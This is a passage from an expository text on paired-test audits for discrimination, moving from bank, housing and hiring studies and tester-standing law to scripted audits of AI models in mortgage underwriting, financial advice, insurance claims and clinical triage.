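The statistical evidence is weaker than the bureau's summary suggests. The bureau used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 6% of the time for encouragement and about 4% of the time for unrequested products. The bureau examined ten main outcomes, so one or two results like these are less surprising than they would be alone. It also found that 48 of 62 individual survey measures favored white testers, 10 favored Black testers and 4 were equal. But all 62 come from the same 100 visits, and a banker in a bad mood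 lowers many of them at once, so they amount to far fewer than 62 separate pieces of evidence.

The study's *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest gap that a test of its size would probably find, was 15 to 20 percentage points. Its testers also visited at most four branches of any bank, so the study could not establish that a particular bank discriminated. An AI assistant is easier to test in this respect because the same product answers every customer, so sending it 50 pairs gives 50 tests of one provider.

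### Gross and net differences

Housing researchers have used much larger samples. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age asked about a home the researchers had picked at random from recent advertisements. Both testers could clearly afford the home.

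Agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, and they told nearly every renter about at least one available home. But Black renters heard about 11.4% fewer units than their white partners, Hispanic renters 12.5% fewer and Asian renters 9.8% fewer. Among buyers, the shortfall was 17.0% for Black testers and 15.5% for Asian testers, with no significant difference for Hispanic testers. In the first national study, in 1977, agents often told Black testers that nothing was available. By 2012, victims typically got an answer that was polite and true but shorter, much as Rosa did.

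Researchers count pairs to measure how often agents treated the two testers differently, which an average shortfall does not show. Suppose an investigator runs 200 pairs. The white tester gets better treatment in 50, the minority tester in 30, and the two do equally well in 120. The *gross* rate is the share of pairs in which the agent favors the white tester, here 25%. The *net* gap is that rate minus the share in which the agent favors the minority tester, here 15%, which leaves 10 percentage points.

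The gross rate does not measure discrimination alone, because it also counts pairs in which chance favored the white tester. Someone may rent the apartment between the first visit and the second, or a tired agent may cut a conversation short. With enough such accidents, the gross rate could be 25% in a city with no discrimination, but then about 25% of pairs should favor the minority tester as well.

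The net gap relies on this symmetry. If accidents favor each tester equally often, the 30 pairs that favor the minority tester are an estimate of how many pairs favor the white tester by accident. The other 20 of the 50 pairs that favor the white tester need another explanation. If race made no difference, a split of 80 unequal pairs at least as lopsided as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. The net gap is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. With only 50 pairs in total and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −7 to 27 points, and the investigator could not rule out a gap of zero.

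The net gap also does not show which 20 pairs involved discrimination. On these assumptions, a minority tester from one of the 50 pairs has about a 40% chance of having met discrimination rather than bad luck. She would need more evidence to prove her own case, such as a recording or a repeat visit.

The net gap can also understate discrimination. Suppose accidents favor each tester in 25 pairs, 25 agents deliberately favor the white tester, and 5 deliberately favor the minority tester, perhaps to steer white customers away from certain buildings. The totals are again 50 and 30, and the net gap is still 10 points, although 12.5% of agents discriminated against the minority tester.

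Pitingolo and Ross (2015) report in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* that, in rental tests where both the Black and the white tester met an agent, the agent told the white tester about more units in 27.5% of tests (the gross rate) and the Black tester about more in 18.5%. The net gap is 9.0 points, a third of the gross rate. A commentary in the Huffington Post objected that the national study's net figures hide how many Black and Latino renters receive different information from white renters.

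Testers can receive different information for reasons other than race. The best evidence on how much of the difference is accidental comes from a 2002 pilot study that sent three testers instead of two, with two of the same race. Any difference between what those two were told must come from something other than race. Pitingolo and Ross say the pilot found no evidence that the net measure understated discrimination. They also found that steering was far too rare to explain the difference between the gross and net measures. The pilot covered only two sites, though, so the net measure is best treated as a cautious estimate rather than an exact one.

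A third tester is expensive, but sending an AI assistant the identical request twice costs almost nothing. An investigator can count how often the answer changes between the two, which gives the *noise floor*. Any gap between groups has to exceed it.

In the housing study, Turner and colleagues had independent coders judge each tester's race from name and voice, and again with a photograph. Testers whom the coders could readily identify as minorities met more discrimination than those who might pass for white, so a test that signals identity weakly can miss a real gap. The researchers also think their results understate discrimination, because all the testers were well qualified and other research finds more discrimination against borderline customers. For the same reason, a test of a lender's assistant that used only customers with excellent credit could miss a gap.

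### Tests without testers

Testers differ in ways that training cannot remove, so researchers have looked for markets, such as car insurance, where they can use fictional customers. In 2016 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, requested quotes from seven large insurers in ten cities for a driver with a good record, changing only whether the driver owned or rented a home. The renter's quotes were 7% higher on average.

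An online quote form normally returns the same price for the same entries, so a single pair can be enough to show that an insurer charges renters more. Changing one entry at a time also shows what caused the difference. In an earlier test, published in 2013, the federation compared two invented women who differed in several ways. One was a single receptionist who rented her home, had a clean driving record and had recently gone without insurance. The other was a married executive who owned her home and had caused an accident. The insurer quoted the receptionist a higher price in two-thirds of 60 comparisons, but the test could not separate the effect of her job from that of her marital status or her lapse in coverage.

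Neither test measured racial discrimination, since renting, like low income, only correlates with race.

The model for paired tests of racial discrimination is a hiring experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan described in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received two strong résumés and two weak ones. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The researchers assigned the names at random so that the applicants would not differ in any other way on average.

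Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white names. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, reanalyzed the data and put the callback rate for Black names 3.0 percentage points lower, holding résumé contents constant. Applicants with white names were therefore called back roughly one and a half times as often as those with Black names. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white names more.

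Researchers call this a *correspondence study*, unlike an *audit study*, which uses live testers. It ends at the callback, so it measures less of the process, but it is cheap to repeat and a tester's manner can't affect the result. However, a name can signal social class as well as race, as it can in tests of AI models.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman published a critique of paired tests in hiring that researchers still debate. They argued, among other things, that two testers with matching résumés may still differ in confidence, accent or charm, which the employer can see but the researcher cannot. Matching can even make this problem worse, because an employer choosing between candidates who are equal on everything important has to decide on whatever small difference is left. Testers may also influence the result themselves.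 In one well-known set of hiring tests, the trainers told them about the "pervasive problem of discrimination", which might have led some to behave as if they expected rejection.

Identical paper applications remove these differences. But Heckman and Siegelman also showed that a test with identical applications can mislead if employers think one group varies more in the qualities they cannot see, even if they believe the two groups are equally good on average.

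Suppose a banker encourages a customer to apply only if the customer's total quality exceeds some bar. Part of this quality is in the file and part is hidden. If the hidden part follows a bell curve centered on zero, the chance of encouragement is

Φ((q + g − c) / s)

Here q is the quality shown in the file, c is the bar, and s is the spread of hidden quality in the customer's group. The term g is the penalty for belonging to a group. It is zero if the banker does not discriminate in this sense and negative if she does. The function Φ converts the result into a probability.

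Let g be zero for everyone, and let the spread be 1 for white customers and 0.8 for Black customers. If the investigator gives both testers weak finances, one unit below the bar, the banker encourages 16% of white testers and 11% of Black testers. Only unusually good hidden quality would lift either tester over the bar, and in this example that is more common among white customers. If both testers have strong finances, one unit above the bar, the banker encourages 84% of white testers and 89% of Black testers. The banker applies no penalty for race in either test, yet the investigator would find discrimination against Black customers in the first and against white customers in the second. The same effect could hide a real penalty.

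Nobody knows which group employers or bankers think varies more. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, the economist David Neumark notes that some earlier theorists expected more variation among Black workers. His own evidence was imprecise but, if anything, suggested less variation among Black workers.

In his 2012 reply, he measures the spread instead of assuming it away. The study has to include both stronger and weaker applications. In the formula, the smaller a group's spread, the more a better application raises its chance of success. If an extra qualification changes one group's results more than the other's, the researcher can use this to estimate the ratio of the two spreads and then solve for g.

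The method relies on strong assumptions. It assumes the bar and the bell curve, and that employers give a qualification the same value whoever holds it. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because giving less credit for a Black applicant's experience is a plausible form of discrimination. If employers discounted all of a Black applicant's qualifications by the same proportion, the method would wrongly show a larger spread. Researchers who vary several qualifications can check whether they all imply the same ratio, but a uniform discount would pass that check.

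Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten studies of race, ethnicity or sexual orientation that had suitable data. The housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. In the labor market, just over half the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is weak evidence that discrimination was absent, since corrected estimates are usually less precise. Still, a gap measured at one level of qualification is less informative than most of the researchers assumed.

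The objection matters less in court than in economics. A banker who gives Rosa a worse answer because the banker believes Hispanic borrowers are less predictable has still treated her differently because of her ethnicity. Neumark makes this point about beliefs about group averages, which US employment law does not allow employers to act on, and it is hard to see why acting on beliefs about spread should be any more lawful. The objection does undermine claims to know why the banker did it and how large the gap would be for customers with other finances.

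When software sends an AI model two requests that are identical except for a name, the part of the objection about testers no longer applies. There is no tester who might seem nervous, wear a better suit or be influenced by a trainer. With enough repeats to rule out chance, a difference in the answers must come from the name. The problem of spread remains in a milder form. If the assistant recommends refinancing only when a case looks good enough, a gap among weak borrowers may shrink or reverse among strong ones. An investigator should therefore send Claire's and Rosa's questions with poor, middling and excellent finances, and report the gap for each.

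In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran the name experiment on language models. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Eight models, none newer than early 2024, rated the candidates. The models generally scored women moderately above men, and minority candidates moderately above white ones.

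Gaebler and colleagues also explain why such a test usually understates disparate impact. If a company deleted every name before the file reached the model, the test would find no gap, yet the model could still score people lower for another trait that is more common in one group. For an advice assistant, that trait might be hesitant English, so an investigator has to vary the writing as well as the name.

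### Can a tester sue?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A tester who never wanted the apartment might seem to have no such injury.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to about available housing because of her race can sue, even if she expected the lie. Havens Realty had told a Black tester that it had no apartments available, while telling a white tester that it did. The Court pointed out that the Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is not, which gave the Black tester a legal right to the truth. The white tester had been told the truth, so he could not sue as a tester. The fair housing group that employed them could sue if the company's conduct had impaired its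 counseling and referral services and drained its resources.

Thirty years later, Neumark wrote that US courts still let organizations bring claims based on tests they had run. The Supreme Court has since become stricter. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) it held that a company's breach of a statute is not enough without concrete harm, and it doubted that not receiving information counts as harm if this has no further effects. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) it dismissed as moot the case of a disabled woman who had sued hundreds of hotels over their websites without planning to stay in them, so it did not decide whether she had standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) it held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to investigate and oppose a practice. It called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it, so *Havens* is still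 law, but mainly for cases with similar facts.

None of these decisions concerned software. Suppose a fair housing group writes a program that asks a lender's assistant about refinancing as 500 invented customers, and those with Hispanic names get worse advice. The invented customers cannot have been injured. The group might argue that it received the bad advice itself, and the Fair Housing Act counts associations as persons. But the right in *Havens* was to truthful information about whether a home is available, and vague mortgage advice is not a false statement about availability. ECOA fits even less well, because it makes a lender liable to an "applicant" and nobody has applied.

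The group's other option is to claim injury to its own work, but the cost of the 500 tests would probably not count. A research group with no clients would probably fail, while a housing counseling agency would have a better argument if its real clients kept arriving with bad advice from the assistant and its counselors had to spend time correcting it.

Groups that want to sue can reduce this risk by using real people as testers, who use their own names and accounts and personally receive the worse answer. They can also look for a real customer to be the plaintiff. If Rosa sues over her own mortgage, her standing rests on the $150 a month, and the results from the 500 invented customers serve as evidence.

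Government agencies do not need an injured tester to sue. The CFPB and the Justice Department have used matched pairs of testers to establish violations of ECOA, including in their 2016 case against BancorpSouth. As of late 2024, however, neither had filed a small business lending suit based on such tests. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous than the federal ones.

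## Scripted audits of lending, insurance and money advice

In a *scripted audit*, software replaces the testers and sends a model the same request many times under different customer identities. The *cue* is the signal that indicates who the customer is, such as a name, a stated race or an old email. A scripted audit can cover thousands of pairs, while the CFPB's bank visits covered 50.

Many scripted audits in finance test a model's loan approvals or claim valuations rather than its advice, because a yes or a dollar figure is easy to compare across thousands of answers. These results are relevant to Rosa because the same model may run both a lender's underwriting tool and its chat assistant. But a gap in decisions about customers does not prove a gap in the advice they get.

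### A mortgage audit from start to finish

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked language models to act as mortgage underwriters. They ran their main experiment in April 2024, so the results describe models that are now several generations old, but the method is still a good template. The same four researchers explain each step in a longer draft with the same title (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

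They began with 1,000 real applications from 2022, taken from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers tested each application with scores of 640, 715 and 790. At each score, they labeled the applicant once as Black and once as white, which made six versions of every application and 6,000 requests in all.

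Each request listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts, state, credit score and race. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to reply with a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. The researchers started a new conversation for each request so that earlier requests could not affect later answers, and they set the model's randomness to the minimum.

They then fitted this equation, once for approvals and once for interest rates:

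outcome = a × (credit score) + b × (Black) + (loan effect) + error

"Black" is 1 for applications labeled Black and 0 for the rest. The loan effect accounts for everything that stays the same across a loan's six versions, such as the income and the house, so b is the average difference between the Black and white versions of the same loan.

The gap in approvals, b, was −8.5 percentage points, the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. For interest rates, b was 0.35 percentage points, equivalent to a drop of about 30 points in credit score. Both gaps were wider for applicants with lower credit scores, reaching 13.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.47 percentage points for interest rates at a score of 654. The approval gap nearly closed at the top of the score range.

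Bowen and colleagues estimate that the extra interest on an average loan at the weaker score would be about $34,500 over 30 years, or $96 a month. Few borrowers keep a mortgage that long, and over seven years the extra payments would come to about $8,000. These amounts are hypothetical. Borrowers would pay them only if a lender adopted the model's decisions from the experiment, and the researchers do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf model.

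A lender's assistant is more likely to be given a customer's name than a statement of their race. When the researchers replaced the race label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates. Naming the state's city with the largest Black population share, instead of the one with the smallest, raised the interest rate by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals. The model also approved applicants labeled as 70 years old 1.6 points less often than those labeled as 30, and charged them interest rates 0.17 points higher. Men and women did about equally well.

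Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The results for approvals were less consistent, partly because one small model, Llama 3 8B, approved everyone, so its approval rates could not differ by race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) avoids this problem by recording how strongly a model prefers "approve" to "deny", and also looks for bias inside the model. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about Black applicants. An auditor who discarded the unanswered requests would miss this difference.

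The researchers also tried to reduce the gaps by putting the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell by 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to their repayment records to check whether the model was pricing real risk. When they told the model the borrower's actual race, it charged Black borrowers 0.43 points more than white borrowers with similar credit. Without that information, the difference was not significant. Black borrowers did not fall behind on payments significantly more often than white borrowers with similar credit, but this is weak evidence that the groups were equally risky. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 points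 less delinquency to 6 points more, when the average rate was about 10%. Even if the risks did differ, ECOA does not let a lender treat race as a measure of risk.

### Later mortgage tests

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, removed race from the request and varied the neighborhood. They took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in 2023 and showed each one to four small open models twice. One version gave the real neighborhood's minority share and relative income. The other gave those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with similar income. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in mostly white neighborhoods.

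These numbers probably overstate what a lender would see. The requests contained no credit score, so the neighborhood was a large part of the information the model had. The models are also much weaker than current ones, and a real lender would have little reason to type a neighborhood's minority percentage into an application.

The study's findings on the reasons for denial are more useful, because those reasons are the part of a decision closest to advice. They tell applicants what to fix before they reapply. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighborhood. Even Mistral-7B, whose approvals barely differed, showed this pattern. The differences were small, with averages of 2.46 reasons against 2.27 in the widest case for Llama-3.1-8B. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a longer list delays or discourages applicants,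 so the study does not show that the longer lists harm customers.

They also tried three instructions against bias, one of which told the model to ignore neighborhood demographics. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some widened them. Across models, the instructions also increased the disparity in how often the model used "Other", a reason that gives the applicant nothing to fix. The single sentence that worked on GPT-4 Turbo is therefore not a general remedy, and a company that adds such an instruction to its system prompt has to repeat the audit to measure the effect.

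Another test found differences in the opposite direction. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose which of two people should get a mortgage, a promotion, priority in medical triage or a similar benefit. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the labels swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and the gap was significant in every scenario except the two medical ones. Ethnicity made almost no difference, although the models chose white candidates very slightly less often.

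The models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time, so the order of the files mattered about as much as the candidates' sex. Forcing the models to choose may also exaggerate a slight preference. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favored women's résumés in head-to-head comparisons but rated men and women more equally when they assessed each résumé alone. Lenders normally judge applications one at a time. Like the other mortgage tests, this one measures decisions but not their financial cost.

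### An agent that knows what its user can afford

In about 325,000 trials, Priyanshu and colleagues tested the advice given by personal agents, which are assistants that can search for products and read their users' files. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each trait had two values and every combination appeared once, so the rich users were no more likely than the poor ones to be executives or to have a chronic illness.

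Each Alex asked 13 models for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado, and a doctoral program in computer science. Each model searched a fixed catalog of 200 options and recommended five. The researchers compared the average price of those five between the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor ones.

Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where the data were reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps for flights ($198) and insurance ($284 a month), compared with $92 and $122 a month for GPT-5.5. For doctoral programs, the largest gap was about $3,800 a year, from Qwen3.5-35B. Larger models did not have smaller gaps, and the smallest gaps came from two small models. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but hardly used the information, while Qwen3.5-2B looked them up in only 30%.

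Compared with an agent that knew nothing about its user, agents recommended insurance that cost wealthy users $172 a month more and poor users $14 a month less. The difference for poor users is too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers then hid one trait at a time. When they hid the financial record, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17, depending on the model, and the insurance gap mostly disappeared. Hiding the job record widened the insurance gap, from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest the agents gave more weight to the financial data that remained.

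Hiding financial data worked partly because of how the study was designed. The invented users' finances were unrelated to their jobs and neighborhoods, so an agent that could not see the finances could not infer them. Real executives in expensive neighborhoods usually have money, so a company that hides the income field from its assistant should expect a smaller improvement.

Agents could also work out a user's wealth from email. Each Alex had an inbox of ten messages, two of them about money. There was no gap when the agent could see only the subject lines. When it could open two messages, Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248, larger than with the full profile. When it could open all ten, the gap fell to $59. This is probably because agents opened the financial messages first. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both in 97% of the two-message trials. An auditor who gives an assistant little customer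 history may therefore measure a different gap from the one long-standing customers experience.

### When dearer means worse

A more expensive recommendation can be better advice. Some of the expensive flights in the catalog were direct or had better cabins, and the insurance plans that agents recommended to wealthier users tended to have lower deductibles and wider coverage.

Suppose one plan costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible, another costs $400 a month with a $1,000 deductible, and both pay all bills above the deductible. Someone with $500 of medical bills in a year would pay $2,300, including premiums, under the cheaper plan and $5,300 under the other. Someone with $10,000 of bills would pay $8,800 and $5,800. The difference in premiums therefore does not show which of them got bad advice. The steering could hurt poorer users most, because they are least able to pay a surprise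 bill of $7,000.

Priyanshu and colleagues included trials that remove much of this ambiguity. The user asked for the cheapest flight, so a more expensive recommendation was a worse one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, so the catalog contained cheap flights and the model could find them. The models' responses rarely mentioned that anything other than price had affected the recommendation.

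The gap in these trials was much smaller for other models, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had steered the most overall. A numerical limit, such as "under $200", brought the gap close to zero in most capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These trials come closer than any other audit described here to showing that an assistant's advice costs the customer money, but they don't establish it, because the prices are averages over five suggestions and nobody bought a ticket. A user who picked the cheapest of the five might have lost much less than $208.

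*Gender differences in financial advice* draws on minutes from about 27,000 real meetings with human advisers. The advisers recommended funds with higher annual costs to women than to men at the same level of risk, and women less often received a rebate on the upfront fee for the same fund. Paying more for the same fund is a loss whatever the customer's tastes, so this difference is a cleaner measure of worse advice. An auditor could test for it by giving an AI assistant a catalog in which some products are identical except for price.

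### Saving and investing

Advice about stocks is harder to score because holding more stocks raises both risk and expected return. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) tested 33 models from five companies with pairs of requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into stock funds. The gap persisted across companies and model generations, and shrank but did not vanish when the request contained more information about the investor.

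Holding 1.8 points less in stocks costs a saver little. Suppose a woman saves $6,000 a year for 30 years at an average return of 5%, and stocks return 4 points a year more than her other investments. The smaller stock holding lowers her return by about 0.07 points a year. She ends up with about $394,000 instead of $399,000, or 1.2% less, and takes slightly less risk.

Choukhmane and colleagues did a much more detailed version of this calculation, simulating whole working lives in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, with realistic job losses, taxes and market returns. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with requests written by men than with requests written by women. There were similar gaps between people with high and low financial literacy, and between people who had and had not used AI for financial guidance before. The 5% gap includes the effect of what each group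 chose to ask, so it is not a measure of discrimination. It also assumes that customers always follow the advice, and it partly reflects the higher average returns from taking more risk.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) tested a wider range of identities. The dataset contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to invented Indian customers. The request for advice stayed the same while the customer's gender, caste, district, education and other traits changed. The model had to guess each customer's current wealth, savings and monthly income, then forecast all three after its advice. Mahajan adds the three amounts together as "total resources".

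When the profiles gave neither caste nor district, the model's average forecast was 60.1% higher for men than for women before the advice and 46.8% higher afterwards. In rupees, the gap grew from 99,300 to 123,300, so about four-fifths of it existed before the model gave any advice. A few very large forecasts inflate these averages. The median forecast was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

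Naming the caste left the gender gap about the same size and added a gap between castes. The model's forecasts for the General category, which covers castes outside India's main affirmative-action groups, were about 72,600 rupees higher than those for the Other Backward Classes, about 114,000 higher than those for the Scheduled Castes (the Dalits) and about 113,000 higher than those for the Scheduled Tribes.

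Naming the district cut the gender gap after advice to 7.9%. Mahajan infers that the model relies on gender when it lacks information about place. But age could explain much of the drop, because the profiles with districts covered only young adults, while the others went up to age 70, where the guesses about wealth were by far the largest.

The evidence on the wording of the advice is mixed. According to a model used as a judge, answers to women leaned toward cautious saving and community support, while answers to men leaned toward investing and starting businesses. A keyword count showed little difference in topics. The audit apparently sent each profile only once, so it cannot show how much answers to the same profile vary, and chance may account for some of the contrast between paired answers. The dataset measures advice to customers, but its rupee figures are guesses about fictional people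 and do not show that anyone would lose money.

### Insurance claims

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026) audited decisions about existing insurance customers. They gave six models 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the damage and details of the car and policy. The gender field read male, female, non-binary or not specified. The researchers also included or left out the claimant's name and, separately, a short account of the accident, which made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations in all. Each model judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible, and how much the insurer should pay.

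With both the name and the account included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Across all versions, the researchers found nine significant differences, seven of them from GPT-4o. When the name was present, GPT-4o recommended $142 to $288 more for claimants with no specified gender than for several other groups. It also recommended $128 more for men than for women when the name was present but the account was missing. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant differences.

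GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one significant difference each, which is weak evidence that gender mattered. The researchers ran 18 sets of comparisons (three outcomes for each of six models), each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm if gender made no difference, so they should expect about one false alarm on average.

The GPT-4o result is stronger, but the claimants' names may explain it, rather than their gender. Every male claimant was named James, every female claimant Mary, every non-binary claimant Alex and every claimant with no specified gender Taylor. When the researchers removed the names, the advantage for claimants with no specified gender was no longer significant.

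This audit measures outcomes in dollars, so a gap between customers is easier to value than in an audit of advice. But no insurer paid these amounts, and nobody knows the correct payout for each claim, so the audit can't show whether GPT-4o set Mary's payout too low or Taylor's too high.

### From a gap in answers to a loss in dollars

An auditor who wants to say what a gap in advice costs needs three numbers:

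average loss per customer = d × f × v

Here d is the difference between two groups in the share of customers who receive the right recommendation, f is the share of customers who follow it, and v is the value of following it.

The refinancing offer that Claire and Rosa asked about saves $150 a month and costs $4,500, so the net gain over five years is at least $4,500. An audit might find that the lender's assistant recommends it to 80% of customers with names like Claire's and 72% of those with names like Rosa's. If half of customers follow the assistant's recommendation, the average loss in Rosa's group is 0.08 × 0.5 × $4,500, or $180 per customer. Across 10,000 such customers, the loss is $1.8 million.

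A scripted audit measures d, and an auditor can often calculate v from the loan terms or the policy. Measuring f requires real customers, and none of the audits described here measured it. An auditor also cannot safely assume that f is the same for everyone. In the meetings that *Gender differences in financial advice* examined, women with more financial aptitude rejected advisers' recommendations more often, but men with more aptitude did not. Customers who recognize poor advice can protect themselves from it, so the loss may fall mostly on those who do not recognize it.

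The average is useful to a regulator deciding whether a gap is worth pursuing. Rosa's own claim depends on her own loss instead.

### Why the findings point in different directions

| Study | Advice or decision | Who fared better | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Decision | White applicants; no clear difference by sex | Calculated for a hypothetical loan |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Decision, with reasons | White neighborhoods, in three of four models | Not measured |
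| Rozado | Decision | Women, slightly; almost no ethnic gap | Not measured |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Advice | Unclear, except that wealthy users who wanted the cheapest flight fared worse | Higher suggested prices, no purchases |
| Foltyn and Olsson | Advice | Men, if more stocks are better | Depends on returns and risk |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Advice | Men, if more stocks are better; no gap by stated race | Simulated over a lifetime |
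| Mahajan | Advice | Men and the General caste category | Only the model's own guesses |
| Huang and colleagues | Decision | Mostly claimants with no specified gender; no gap in three of six models | Simulated payouts |

The findings conflict most on race. Explicitly labeling mortgage applicants as Black lowered their approval rate by 8.5 points in 2024, yet stated race made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's investment advice or to the choices of the 20 models that Rozado tested. In the hiring experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, models from early 2024 or before rated minority candidates slightly higher than white ones.

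Developers may have trained newer models to disregard such labels, which would explain the recent null results. But models of about the same age penalized Black borrowers and favored minority job applicants, so the task must matter too. Perhaps text about mortgages links race with denial, while text about hiring links it with diversity programs. None of these studies tested old and new models on the same mortgage files, so it is unclear how much the model's age matters relative to the task. The closest comparison is in insurance claims, where GPT-4o produced seven significant differences and GPT-5 produced one. Gaps by wealth show no such improvement, and some of the newest models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested had the largest.

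A lender cannot offset one kind of gap against another. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects men and white applicants as well as women and Black applicants, so a model that picks the woman in 56% of matched pairs also exposes the lender to legal risk.

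## Audits of clinical triage and treatment advice

Most of the financial audits could show only that two customers got different answers, but medical audits can often also show which answer was wrong. Before sending a case to a model, an auditor can ask doctors to agree on how soon the patient needs care, then mark every answer against their decision. This gives an error rate for each group of patients, which is a better measure of harm than a count of differences.

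### Scoring against a reference answer

Suppose an assistant tells a white patient to go to the emergency department now, and tells a Black patient with identical symptoms to see a doctor within two days. If the doctors classed the case as an emergency, the assistant has endangered the Black patient through *under-triage*, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than their condition requires. If the doctors decided that the patient should be seen within two days, the Black patient got the right advice and the white patient faces an unnecessary hospital bill.

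*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) rates urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the doctors' rating from the chatbot's, so −1 means under-triage by one level. Because a chatbot that errs equally in both directions would average zero, the main result is the share of true emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent. The chatbots made 23 such errors and expressed high confidence in every one, so a patient could not have spotted the errors from the chatbot's stated confidence.

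Instead of asking a panel of doctors for the reference answer, some auditors use what hospital staff decided at the time or what happened to the patient afterwards. Past decisions are easy to collect but may contain the bias the auditor is looking for. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research on matched emergency cases in which Black patients got lower urgency scores and waited longer than white patients. If an audit used those scores as its reference answers, a model that reproduced them exactly would get a perfect result.

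### The test of ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions. Two days later, a team based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it through the public website. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios from 21 fields, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The physicians worked from 85 citations to clinical guidelines and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect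 agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). They accepted only one level as correct for half the vignettes and either of two adjacent levels for the other half.

The researchers then tested each vignette in 16 versions, covering every combination of whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance, and whether it included a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that "it's nothing serious". They sent each of the resulting 960 messages once, in a new conversation, and required the answer to include one of four letters.

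ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. Among vignettes with one correct level, it was right for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days. It over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

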